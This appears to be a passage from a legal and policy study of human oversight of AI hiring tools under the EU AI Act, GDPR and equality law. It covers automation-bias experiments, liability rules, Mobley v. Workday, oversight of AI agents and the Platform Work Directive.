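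Darapaneni and colleagues go further and treat the reviewer's approvals as evidence that the oversight was badly designed. This is right for a reviewer who has 300 cases a day and no figures broken down by group. It would be too generous to one who had plenty of time, knew about the bias and approved the freezes without reading the cases. They present this position as a proposition and note that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the person who reviews its actions.

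### Whether answerability makes reviewers more careful

The opposing argument is that overseers who never have to answer for a decision have little reason to check it. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems can weaken their users' sense of responsibility, which could erode accountability. Jauhiainen's bachelor's thesis, *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), concludes from a literature review that holding overseers accountable improves their performance and how they gather and process information.

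Much of the evidence comes from flight simulations. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always right. Even so, the students followed the aid in an average of 3.92 of the 6 cases where the other instruments contradicted its recommendation. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18.

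Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested accountability as a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who were made accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong recommendations. Making students accountable for other parts of the task, such as response times, did not have the same benefit. So an employer that holds recruiters accountable for how quickly they fill a vacancy should not expect them to check the tool more carefully.

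In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in a simulator made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not accountability had been imposed on them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The link does not show that an employer can create the feeling by telling people they are responsible.

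In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested this in hiring. They gave 93 people, nine in ten of them full-time students, a dashboard that rated ten applicants for a job. Participants had up to ten minutes to choose five, and then did the same for a second job. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

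The researchers divided the participants into three groups. The first received only basic instructions. The second also read that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential. The third read about Article 22 of the GDPR, and the researchers told them that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment, were responsible for the decision and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

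| Result | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Told they were responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Right applicants chosen out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The third group felt more responsible, but they did not check significantly more than the first group or choose better applicants. The warning about errors led people to do more of some kinds of checking, such as opening detail pages for the first job, but it did not significantly improve their choices. Across all three groups, people who looked at more of the applicants' details tended to choose better.

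The task was probably too easy for the groups' choices to differ much, since every group averaged more than four right answers out of five. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. Kupfer and colleagues add that participants in any experiment expect the researchers to evaluate them, so even the first group may have felt accountable. Nobody's job was at risk, and the third group never actually had to justify their choices.

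There is little later evidence. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss as another in which accountability improved performance, but adds that most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people. Nobody appears to have tested whether the threat of legal or professional consequences makes working recruiters notice more discrimination.

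Kupfer and colleagues offer another explanation for their result, based on earlier research which found that people perform better when they have to answer for how they reach a decision, but not when they have to answer for how it turns out. This matters for the design of a recruiter's job. An employer could check whether the recruiter opened the CV, looked at the relevant evidence and recorded a reason, or it could punish the recruiter if an appointment goes badly.

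Punishing bad results could make recruiters follow the tool more closely. Suppose a recruiter thinks there is a 60% chance that the tool has wrongly ranked an applicant low. If the recruiter invites her, there is a 40% chance that the interview will go badly, and the manager will know who departed from the ranking. If the recruiter accepts the ranking, the company will probably miss a good applicant, but nobody will find out. A recruiter who mainly wants to avoid blame will therefore accept the ranking, even though it is probably wrong.

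### Who bears the legal consequences in the EU

Most of the EU law that applies to a hiring tool places the consequences on organisations.

| Law | Who is normally liable | For what | What a rejected applicant can get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Provider or deployer | Breaching duties such as those on human oversight | Nothing directly, because the money is a fine |
| GDPR, Article 82 | Controller, usually the employer | Damage from unlawful processing of personal data | Compensation |
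| EU equality directives and national law | Employer | Discrimination in recruitment | A remedy under national law, such as compensation |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, including a software company | Certain kinds of damage from a defective product | Nothing for discrimination alone |

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a provider or deployer that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A multinational employer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, but a small software company with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a benefits agency might face no fine.

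These fines can cover failures of oversight. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider that fails to enable awareness of automation bias can be fined because Article 14 requires it to do so, Article 16 includes that requirement among providers' duties, and Article 99 sets fines for breaching those duties. A deployer that appoints an untrained recruiter as overseer breaches Article 26, which can also be fined under Article 99. But the high-risk duties for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027, so no authority can yet fine anyone for breaching them.

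The recruiter is neither a provider nor a deployer, and Article 99 does not provide for fining someone who only carries out oversight for an employer. A self-employed person who uses a ranking tool to hire an assistant would be both deployer and overseer, and could be fined as the deployer.

The GDPR also limits how far an organisation can blame its staff. In *GP v juris* (2024), a German company kept sending marketing to a customer who had objected, and argued that someone under its authority had failed to follow instructions. The Court of Justice held that a controller cannot escape liability merely by pointing to such a failure. An employer otherwise liable to compensate an applicant under Article 82 could not avoid paying just by saying that the recruiter had ignored the training.

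A recruiter's liability to the employer depends on national law. German labour courts limit how much an employee owes the employer for damage caused at work. An employee normally pays nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and the full amount for intent and usually for gross negligence. In France, an employee generally owes the employer money only for a fault committed with intent to harm. Employers in both countries can still discipline or dismiss a recruiter for serious failures, so the recruiter's main risk may be losing the job rather than paying damages.

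Members of regulated professions have more to lose. A doctor who approves an AI system's wrong diagnosis without examining the patient may have to answer to a professional body, which can restrict or remove the right to practise. Recruiters generally have no such body. Prosecutors can also charge individuals directly, as they charged Vasquez. In France, a recruiter who deliberately refuses to hire someone because of their origin or sex commits a crime, but one who simply trusted a biased ranking would lack the necessary intent.

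The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people claim compensation under national fault-based rules. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

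Rejected applicants lost less from the withdrawal of the proposed directive than it might seem. According to its preamble, the directive did not need to cover damage caused by a human decision when the AI system had only given advice. Wilson, Swana and colleagues report the criticism that this gave companies an incentive to describe their systems as having a human in the loop. An employer could have argued that the directive did not apply because its recruiter had made the decision.

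The new Product Liability Directive is wider in one respect, because it makes manufacturers, including software companies, liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products that go on the market after that date. But it compensates people only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data that people use only for work.

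The directive does not list discrimination as a kind of harm, and its preamble says that discrimination alone cannot trigger liability under it. An applicant who developed clinical depression after a biased rejection would have suffered a listed harm. She would still have to show that the tool was defective, which the directive defines as less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her illness.

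### Why one decision rarely proves automation bias

An applicant who blames the recruiter has to show that the recruiter relied too much on the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this is difficult because a legal dispute usually concerns one or a few decisions, while psychologists need many observations to establish a bias and normally collect them in experiments. Repeating a company's review process as an experiment for a court case would probably cost too much and take too long.

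A simple calculation shows how little one decision reveals. Suppose a court starts out thinking it equally likely that a recruiter reads each CV carefully or approves everything unread. A careful recruiter would agree with the tool 90% of the time, and one who reads nothing would agree every time. After the recruiter has agreed with the tool in n cases in a row, the probability that they read nothing is:

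P(reads nothing) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

After one case, the probability that the recruiter is careless rises only from 50% to 53%, but after 30 cases it is 96%. Carelessness is harder to prove when the tool is better. If a careful recruiter would agree with the tool 99% of the time, 30 cases raise the probability to only 57%, and the court would need about 300 to reach 95%.

Even then, the applicant would have proved only that the recruiter was usually careless, not that the recruiter failed to read this CV. The two sides may also disagree about what a fair decision would have been.

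Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the most practical kind of evidence. A psychologist could examine the recruiter's training, the screen and the time stamps on each decision. Forty approvals in four minutes, for example, would be hard to justify. Such testimony depends on good records, but the AI Act only requires employers to keep logs for at least six months, so an applicant who learns of the problem a year later may find that the employer has deleted them.

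The difficulty also harms conscientious recruiters. A recruiter who read the CV before agreeing with the tool cannot easily prove it if the only record is a click. A short note of the reasons, written at the time, protects both the recruiter and the applicant.

Equality law offers the applicant another route. Under the EU directives, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. The applicant need not show whether the cause was the tool, the recruiter's prejudice or automation bias. Those facts can still be hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what criteria. It added that an employer's complete refusal to give information could count as one of the facts suggesting discrimination.

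### Mobley v. Workday: suing the software company

In the United States, Derek Mobley has sued Workday, which makes hiring software, instead of the employers that used it. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was rejected every time. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. The timing suggests that no recruiter had read the application. It would be harder to infer that a recruiter had read it carelessly.

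Mobley sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability (*Mobley v. Workday*). Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to continue because US employment discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to Workday's software part of their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants. She rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

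In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to continue as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. Workday told the court that employers had used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period in question. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, and the court can still end the collective action if the applicants' situations prove too different.

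The case matters for oversight because thousands of applicants together may be able to show that a tool ranks older people lower wherever employers use it. It also matters because a software company could be held liable for discrimination while its customers' own liability remains, and no individual recruiter is a defendant.

A European applicant might not be able to do the same. The US argument depends on the wording of US statutes, and EU equality law mainly targets employers. The *SCHUFA* judgment would not help, because it concerned data protection and a company that had calculated the score itself.

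### Strict liability without an individual overseer

If organisations pay in any case, the law could make them strictly liable for every discriminatory decision their systems influence, and drop the requirement to appoint an overseer. An applicant would not have to prove automation bias, and nobody would gain by blaming the recruiter. The employer could choose the cheapest way to prevent discrimination, whether a better tool, regular audits or a recruiter with more time.

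EU law already makes employers liable for some discrimination without proof of fault. In *Dekker* (1990), a training centre had refused to employ a woman because she was pregnant. The Court of Justice held that where a country uses civil liability to enforce equal treatment, a breach is enough to make the employer fully liable. An employer that rejects women because of a biased ranking therefore cannot defend itself by saying that it meant well or its recruiter was careful. In cases of indirect discrimination, however, where a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage, the employer may be able to justify the rule.

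Strict liability has failed to end discrimination in hiring because so few applicants ever find out about it. Suppose a wrongful rejection entitles an applicant to €8,000, but only one in 50 wronged applicants discovers it and wins. The employer's expected cost is:

€8,000 ÷ 50 = €160 per wrongful rejection

If preventing each unfair rejection would cost €400 in a recruiter's time, an employer that cared only about money would not do it, even though each one costs an applicant €8,000. Making employers publish their selection rates would help more applicants find out that they were treated unfairly, and fines could close some of the gap between what an unfair rejection costs the employer and what it costs the applicant.

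Strict liability also provides only one of the four parts of accountability, consequences with redress. Someone would still need the duty to examine the case, the control to change it and the knowledge to explain it. An employer could settle every claim without finding out what its tool was doing.

Strict liability would keep recruiters from being the moral crumple zone in court, but it would not necessarily protect them at work. An employer that has just paid compensation may look for someone to discipline, and the recruiter who approved the rejection is an obvious candidate.

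The organisations should compensate applicants whether or not a recruiter was at fault. Recruiters should have to explain how they reached each decision. They should face personal consequences only for deliberate discrimination, or for failing to do a task they had the time, information and authority to do. Before disciplining a recruiter, the employer would have to show it had provided all three. Under this test, Vasquez would still bear some blame for watching television, but a recruiter with sixteen seconds per CV would bear almost none for a bias that no single CV could reveal.

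## Whether the AI Act's assigned roles meet both grounds

More than a dozen articles of the AI Act affect whether a recruiter has enough time, information and authority to oversee a tool. They divide duties, information and powers among five parties. The table lists the main provisions for a hiring tool and leaves out other laws.

| Role | Duty | Information | Power | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
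| Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it (Art. 14(1)); examine its data for bias (Art. 10(2)) | Data on how the system performs in use (Art. 72(2)) | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system (Art. 20(1)) | Fine (Art. 99(4)) |
| Deployer | Appoint and support overseers (Art. 26(2)); monitor the system (Art. 26(5)) | Instructions for use (Art. 13(3)); logs (Art. 26(6)) | Organise oversight (Art. 26(3)); suspend use (Art. 26(5)) | Fine (Art. 99(4)) |
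| Appointed overseer | None directly; the deployer assigns the task (Art. 26(2)) | Enough to understand the system and interpret its output (Art. 14(4)(a) and (c)) | Override or stop the system (Art. 14(4)(d) and (e)), with authority from the deployer (Art. 26(2)) | No fine (Art. 99(4) does not list overseers) |
| Public authority | Evaluate systems that may present a risk (Art. 79(2)) | Documentation, data sets and sometimes source code (Art. 74(12) and (13)) | Order correction, withdrawal or recall (Art. 79(2)) | The member state must report on whether its resources are adequate (Art. 70(6)) |
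| Affected person | None (Art. 2(1)(g) brings affected persons under the Act without giving them duties) | Notice that the system is in use (Art. 26(11)); an explanation of the decision (Art. 86(1)) | Complain to the authority (Art. 85) | Lives with the decision; Art. 99 provides for fines, not compensation |

For non-discrimination, the main weakness is that no article clearly requires anyone to compare how often the tool shortlists actual female and male applicants. Article 10(2) requires the provider to examine its training and test data for bias. Article 4a lets employers use sensitive data to look for bias but "does not create any obligation" to do so. Suppose the wording of one company's job descriptions causes the tool to shortlist women at three quarters of the rate for men. The provider's test data would not show the gap, the recruiter could not see it in individual files, and the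 employer might never look for it. Article 26(5) requires the employer to monitor the tool, but only "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the employer has a clear duty to compare the rates only if the provider's instructions include it.

The Act does better on accountability. It puts the duties and fines on organisations rather than on the overseer, who is therefore less likely to become a moral crumple zone in court. Article 87 also extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. This would protect a recruiter who told the authority that sixteen seconds per CV was too little, but not one whose manager marked them down for overriding the ranking too often.

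The Act's assigned roles fall short on redress. The authority must take an applicant's complaint into account in its surveillance work, but it does not have to decide her case. She has to rely on equality and data protection law for compensation.

Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly supports fairness, and they identify four gaps:

- a rigid division of roles between provider, deployer and overseer;
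- oversight measures that are mainly technical, with no explicit mention of organisational ones;
- neglect of the side effects of explanations;
- no safeguard for the time a reviewer has.

They wrote before the 2026 amendments, but the amending regulation left Articles 13, 14, 26, 85 and 86 as they were.

### Whether providers and deployers must share information

Under Article 14, the provider identifies the oversight measures, although it may know little about where and how deployers will use the system. Corrêa and colleagues are only partly right when they object that this makes the deployer a "mere executor" of the provider's measures and that the Act does not oblige the two to cooperate.

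Article 13 requires the provider to supply the system with instructions for use that cover its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, the oversight measures and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. A software company that knows its tool misreads foreign degrees therefore has to tell its customers.

Information is less certain to flow back from deployers to providers. Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant". Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Deployers may supply some of this data, but Article 72 does not require them to.

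The duty is stricter for serious incidents. A deployer that identifies one must immediately inform the provider and then the authority. Article 3(49) defines serious incidents to include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so an employer that finds its tool has caused unlawful discrimination would normally have to report it. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must correct the system and, where applicable, inform deployers.

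Many useful warnings don't count as incidents. Suppose recruiters at one company override the tool for nine out of ten nurses who trained in Poland. That alone does not prove discrimination, and the employer may not think it relevant enough to report. If recruiters at forty other companies do the same and their employers don't report it either, the software company never learns of the pattern.

Elsewhere, the Act explicitly requires cooperation. Under Article 25(2), the original maker of a system must "closely cooperate" with a company that turns it into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs, and since 2026 it has named suppliers of AI models. The Act sets no equivalent duty between a software company and its ordinary customers. Articles 13, 26(5) and 72 therefore amount to a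 duty to inform buyers at the sale and report serious problems later, but not a duty to keep exchanging information.

Corrêa and colleagues recommend that the provider and deployer discuss oversight before the system is first used. For now, an employer that wants this discussion has to negotiate for it in the contract.

### Time, support and organisation

The criticism that the Act neglects organisational measures is fair for Article 14 but not for Article 26. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to follow the instructions for use. But this duty depends on what the instructions contain. An employer that allows sixteen seconds per CV breaks the law if the instructions call for at least three minutes. If the instructions don't mention time, Article 26(1) sets no requirement for it, and a company that markets its tool as saving time has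 little reason to mention it.

The phrase "necessary support" in Article 26(2) most naturally means whatever overseers need to do the things listed in Article 14(4), and it does not depend on the instructions. A recruiter who has sixteen seconds cannot interpret a score properly or decide whether to disregard it, so necessary support should include enough time. But an employer could dispute this interpretation until a court or regulator settles the matter.

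Corrêa and colleagues accept that a law covering so many uses could not set a number of minutes, but argue that it could have required "sufficient time", judged by good practice in each field. They also argue that because Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, deployers have an obligation to identify and test the overseer's tasks. This argument is weak, since being free to organise something does not normally oblige anyone to do it well. Article 26(2) supports the same conclusion more directly.

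Article 27 adds a requirement that only some deployers carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, these include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council would have to make the assessment before using the CV-ranking tool, but a supermarket chain would not.

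The council would have to describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool may affect, and what harm they could suffer. It would also have to describe its human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It would then send the results to the market surveillance authority.

Article 27 requires the council to describe its oversight but sets no standard for it. The council could truthfully write that one officer will check 300 applications a day, though this would give the authority written evidence that the officer lacks the necessary support. The supermarket creates no such record under Article 27, but the GDPR may require it to carry out a data protection impact assessment. Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires it to use the provider's information for that assessment.

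### Explanations for overseers and applicants

Under Articles 13 and 14, explanations are meant to help the overseer. But Corrêa and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system was competent, and made no effort to engage with it. An explanation can also increase trust in a system that is malfunctioning. They add that the Act also does not account for how badly people tend to perform when they suddenly have to take over from an automated system.

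The Act contains no warning about these effects, but it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". Suppose recruiters in a provider's test catch 12 of 20 planted errors when they see only a score, and 8 when they see the score with an explanation. The provider would then struggle to argue that the explanation helps meet this requirement. The law can therefore cover the problem, but a provider has to run the test to find it.

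At present, a provider can prevent recruiters from forming an independent view by showing the score first. As one remedy, Corrêa and colleagues suggest a flexible screen that lets the employer decide when recruiters see the tool's output. They also recommend training on psychological effects other than automation bias.

Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision may ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in it and the decision's main elements. This applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system under Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

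This right is wider than those under Article 22 of the GDPR, because it covers decisions in which a recruiter took part. The applicant who ran her family's shop might learn that the tool had ranked her 412th out of 900, that her apparent employment gap had lowered her score, and that the recruiter had stopped at number 50. This answer provides the explanation that accountability requires, and it could also help her establish the facts from which a court may presume discrimination.

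The right to an explanation has limits. The employer must give the explanation but may not know why the tool gave the applicant her score. The applicant learns about her own case, not the shortlisting rates for women and men, and she gains no right to a new decision.

It is also unclear when the right begins. Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, which the EU postponed to December 2027, but the EU did not postpone Article 86 itself. The exemption for older tools whose design stays the same appears to cover Article 86 too, so some applicants may never be able to use the right.

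### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Apart from the postponement and the new rules for public authorities, these changes matter most for oversight.

| Article | Change | Effect on oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Organisations must support the development of AI literacy, instead of ensuring a sufficient level as far as they can | Lowers the general standard for staff |
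| 4a | Deployers may process sensitive data to look for bias | Allows more parties to look, but requires none of them to |
| 25 | More detailed duties to help a new provider | Gives an employer that becomes a provider a better chance of getting technical information |
| 27 | Deployers may refer to their data protection impact assessment | Reduces repetition, with the same topics to cover |
| 72(3) | Guidance with a voluntary template replaces a binding template for monitoring plans | Gives providers more freedom over what they monitor |
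| 96(1)(a) | The Commission's guidelines must now cover Article 26 | Should clarify the deployer's duties |

The European Union says in the preamble that it changed Article 4 because of the burden on companies, especially smaller ones. It also requires the Commission and the member states to help, such as by providing practical examples and training opportunities.

Article 4 has applied since February 2025, while Article 26(2) does not yet apply. An employer can now comply by offering its recruiters a suitable course. Even after December 2027, this weaker standard will govern colleagues who do not oversee the tool, such as a hiring manager who uses the shortlist.

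Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. People who think its oversight duties are too vague have a similar reason to be disappointed, since the amendments do not explain what "necessary support" means.

### Standards and guidelines on oversight

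Harmonised standards should eventually give providers more detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on human oversight as part of a "trustworthiness framework", but had not published a standard on it by late October 2026. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting separate guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, but a provider that followed it would not be presumed to comply with the Act on that basis alone.

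The presumption of conformity covers the requirements for the system, such as those in Article 14. Even a finished standard therefore could not show that a particular employer gives its recruiters enough time.

Guidelines could be more useful to employers. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists those the Commission planned to develop during 2026, including guidelines on the high-risk requirements, the obligations of providers and deployers, and substantial modification. It also lists a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment.

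The amended Act sets a deadline of 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring plans, but none for the guidelines on deployers' duties under Article 26. The European Union says only that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "in due time". If the Article 26 guidelines came out as late as September 2027, an employer would have about three months to change its recruiters' workload and training before the duties applied.

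### Checklists and empirical tests

For a hiring tool, Article 43(2) lets the provider assess its own compliance before the sale, with no outside body involved. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect methods of assessing oversight to range from simple checklists to experiments with real overseers.

A checklist would turn Article 14 into questions for an auditor, who would ask whether the overseer knows about the tendency to trust the output too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. A small company could afford this, but a company that allowed sixteen seconds per CV might still answer yes to all three questions. Langer and colleagues also point out that a checklist can never be complete, because an auditor could always ask for more detail, such as which skills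 the overseer needs or how long a shift may last.

An empirical test measures whether the overseers do their job. Researchers might observe recruiters for a set period and count how many faulty outputs the recruiters detect and correctly override, or they might compare two screen designs. This gives much better evidence, but it requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test when the software or the staff change.

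Small tests are of little use because their results are too imprecise. If a recruiter catches 7 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%. If the recruiter catches 70 of 100, the interval narrows to about 60% to 79%. To make the task resemble normal work, if only one CV in 20 contains an error, a test with 100 errors requires 2,000 CVs. At three minutes each, this takes 100 hours. A company with one recruiter could not spare that time, but the provider could recruit 20 people from among its customers for five hours each.

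Both methods also need the fairness standard that the Act leaves open. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always justify its approach afterwards as the best possible. They suggest using a checklist first and adding an experiment if the result is unclear.

For hiring tools, it would make more sense to divide the work by who controls what. The provider could test its screening tool in an experiment after every major change, and the employer could complete a checklist of measurements. Asking how many seconds recruiters spent on each CV last month is better than asking whether they have had training, because the employer could answer the training question with a certificate. The checklist could also include the share of low-ranked CVs that recruiters opened and the effect of their overrides on each group.

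### AI agents and the sceptical view

Article 14 is easiest to apply to a system that produces one output at a time, such as a ranking that a recruiter can accept or change. An AI agent instead pursues a goal through many actions, often using other software. A hiring agent might write an advertisement, search for candidates, question them by email, rank them and book interviews. If it took 200 actions for each of 50 vacancies a week, checking each action for 20 seconds would take a person about 56 hours a week.

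*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act rests on three assumptions that hold less well for agents: that a system has clear limits when a company starts using it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be divided among separate roles. One of its examples is a set of 2025 trials in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, an improved version lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. No single output caused the losses, so a reviewer could not have prevented them by overriding one output.

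Models have improved a great deal since those trials, but a capable agent can raise the same problem. Suppose the hiring agent gives interview slots to whichever shortlisted candidates reply first. Each booking is reasonable, but after 50 vacancies, people who care for children during the day may have had far fewer interviews than others.

The sceptical argument also applies to the division of roles. One company may develop the model, another may build the agent and a third may use the agent, and each knows only part of what it can do. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that disclosure duties do not solve this fragmentation, and that occasional checks do not equip regulators to intervene in what agents do.

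If an employer uses a general-purpose agent for hiring when the agent's maker has ruled this out, the employer can become the provider. It would then have to meet Article 14 for a system it did not build, with no right to the maker's help. The division of roles fails in this case, and agents make such cases more likely because they can do so many different tasks.

### Oversight set in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* agrees that nobody can usefully review every action, but argues that people can oversee an agent by setting its terms beforehand. The deployer writes what the paper calls a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For a hiring agent, they might be:

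- the purpose, such as finding ten suitable candidates for interview;
- limits on what the agent may do, such as a ban on sending rejections;
- considerations for cases that the rules do not settle, such as that a gap for family care is no sign of unreliability;
- triggers for calling in a person, such as a shortlisting rate for women below 80% of the rate for men.

The agent then works within these terms. Afterwards someone compares the record of its actions with the agenda and revises the agenda where necessary. In the paper's example, an agent manages correspondence for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students, whose requests tend to come at short notice. The group's head can see this only by looking at the whole week, and can then tell the agent to give students priority.

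*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* considers this compatible with Article 14. The agent's design must let the deployer state its reasons in a form the agent can follow, inspect what the agent did and change the agenda. The paper links these features to the overseer's ability to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

It does not link them to awareness of automation bias, the remaining ability in Article 14(4). This is a serious omission because the person who inspects the record relies partly on justifications the agent produced. A recruiter who too readily trusts a score alone may be even less critical of a well-written justification.

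In this scheme, the deployer writes the agenda as part of its duties under Article 26, and the provider builds an agent that can follow it. The paper leaves open whether writing an agenda could count as a "substantial modification", which would make the deployer a provider under Article 25 and so penalise the most careful employers. Under Article 3(23), a change that the provider planned for in its original assessment is not a substantial modification, so the provider could avoid this problem by including the writing of agendas in the design it assesses.

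The paper distinguishes four ways in which such oversight can fail, and they fit the Act's roles fairly well.

| Failure | Example in hiring | Who mainly has to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | The employer tells the agent to fill interview slots quickly and forgets people who can reply only in the evening | Deployer |
| Translation | The software cannot turn the employer's instruction about family care into something the agent can use | Provider |
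| Compliance | The agent receives the instruction but does not follow it | Provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the interviews with the agenda | Deployer, or the provider if the records are unusable |

If harm occurs even though everyone was careful, the deployer still has to answer for it, because it had the opportunity to take precautions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* calls this strict moral answerability. Answering means giving an account of what happened, and blame follows only if the deployer can neither justify nor excuse the harm. If the provider's software also failed, both owe a full account, so the applicant cannot be sent from one to the other as OQ was in the SCHUFA case. The paper does not settle who should pay compensation.

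In its account of responsibility, the paper assumes that one person sets the agenda and supervises the agent, and it expressly excludes institutions from that role. But most deployers of high-risk systems are institutions. At a large employer, the head office might write the agenda, a manager might set the targets and a recruiter might inspect the records. Unless the employer decides in advance who is responsible for what, the recruiter could be blamed for an agenda that someone else wrote. The paper also admits that written agendas and regular inspections could become "oversight theatre", and that the person in charge needs protected time to do the work properly.

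Oversight set in advance would not be enough under the GDPR either. If the agent rejects an applicant without anyone considering her case, the decision is likely to count as solely automated, however good the agenda is. An employer could therefore let the agent search for candidates and arrange interviews under an agenda, but have it stop before every rejection so that a recruiter can decide whether to reject the applicant.

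*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* is more cautious, finding that current agents do not appear to meet its design requirements in any demanding sense. It concludes that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on those requirements, organisations should postpone using it until agents can meet them.

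## How other laws assign oversight

The AI Act does not protect a recruiter whose manager marks them down for overriding the CV-ranking tool too often. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, does protect overseers from this, but only at companies that organise work through apps or websites. It also gives workers a stronger right of review than the AI Act gives applicants. Canada, California, South Korea and the UK have their own rules. These laws differ in whom they make responsible, what an overseer must be able to do, what protects the overseer and what the affected person can demand.

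### Who falls under the Platform Work Directive

The directive applies to "digital labour platforms" such as Uber and Deliveroo, which organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor those individuals or make decisions about them. Simet and Bacciarelli report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. The directive's rules on algorithms cover self-employed workers as well as employees. They apply even to systems that only support a decision, so a platform can't avoid the rules by having a person merely approve what the system recommends.

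A platform must tell job applicants about any automated system before selection starts, but the rules on human oversight and review protect people who already work through the platform, typically couriers whose accounts it suspends.

A platform that writes its own software is both provider and deployer. A courier then deals with one company that holds all the information and cannot send her to a supplier for the rest of the explanation.

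### Evaluation with workers' representatives

Article 10(1) requires platforms to oversee their systems and to evaluate, at least every two years, how individual decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment. Workers' representatives must take part. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future, which can mean changing the system or ending its use. The representatives receive information on the evaluation, as do workers and authorities who ask for it.

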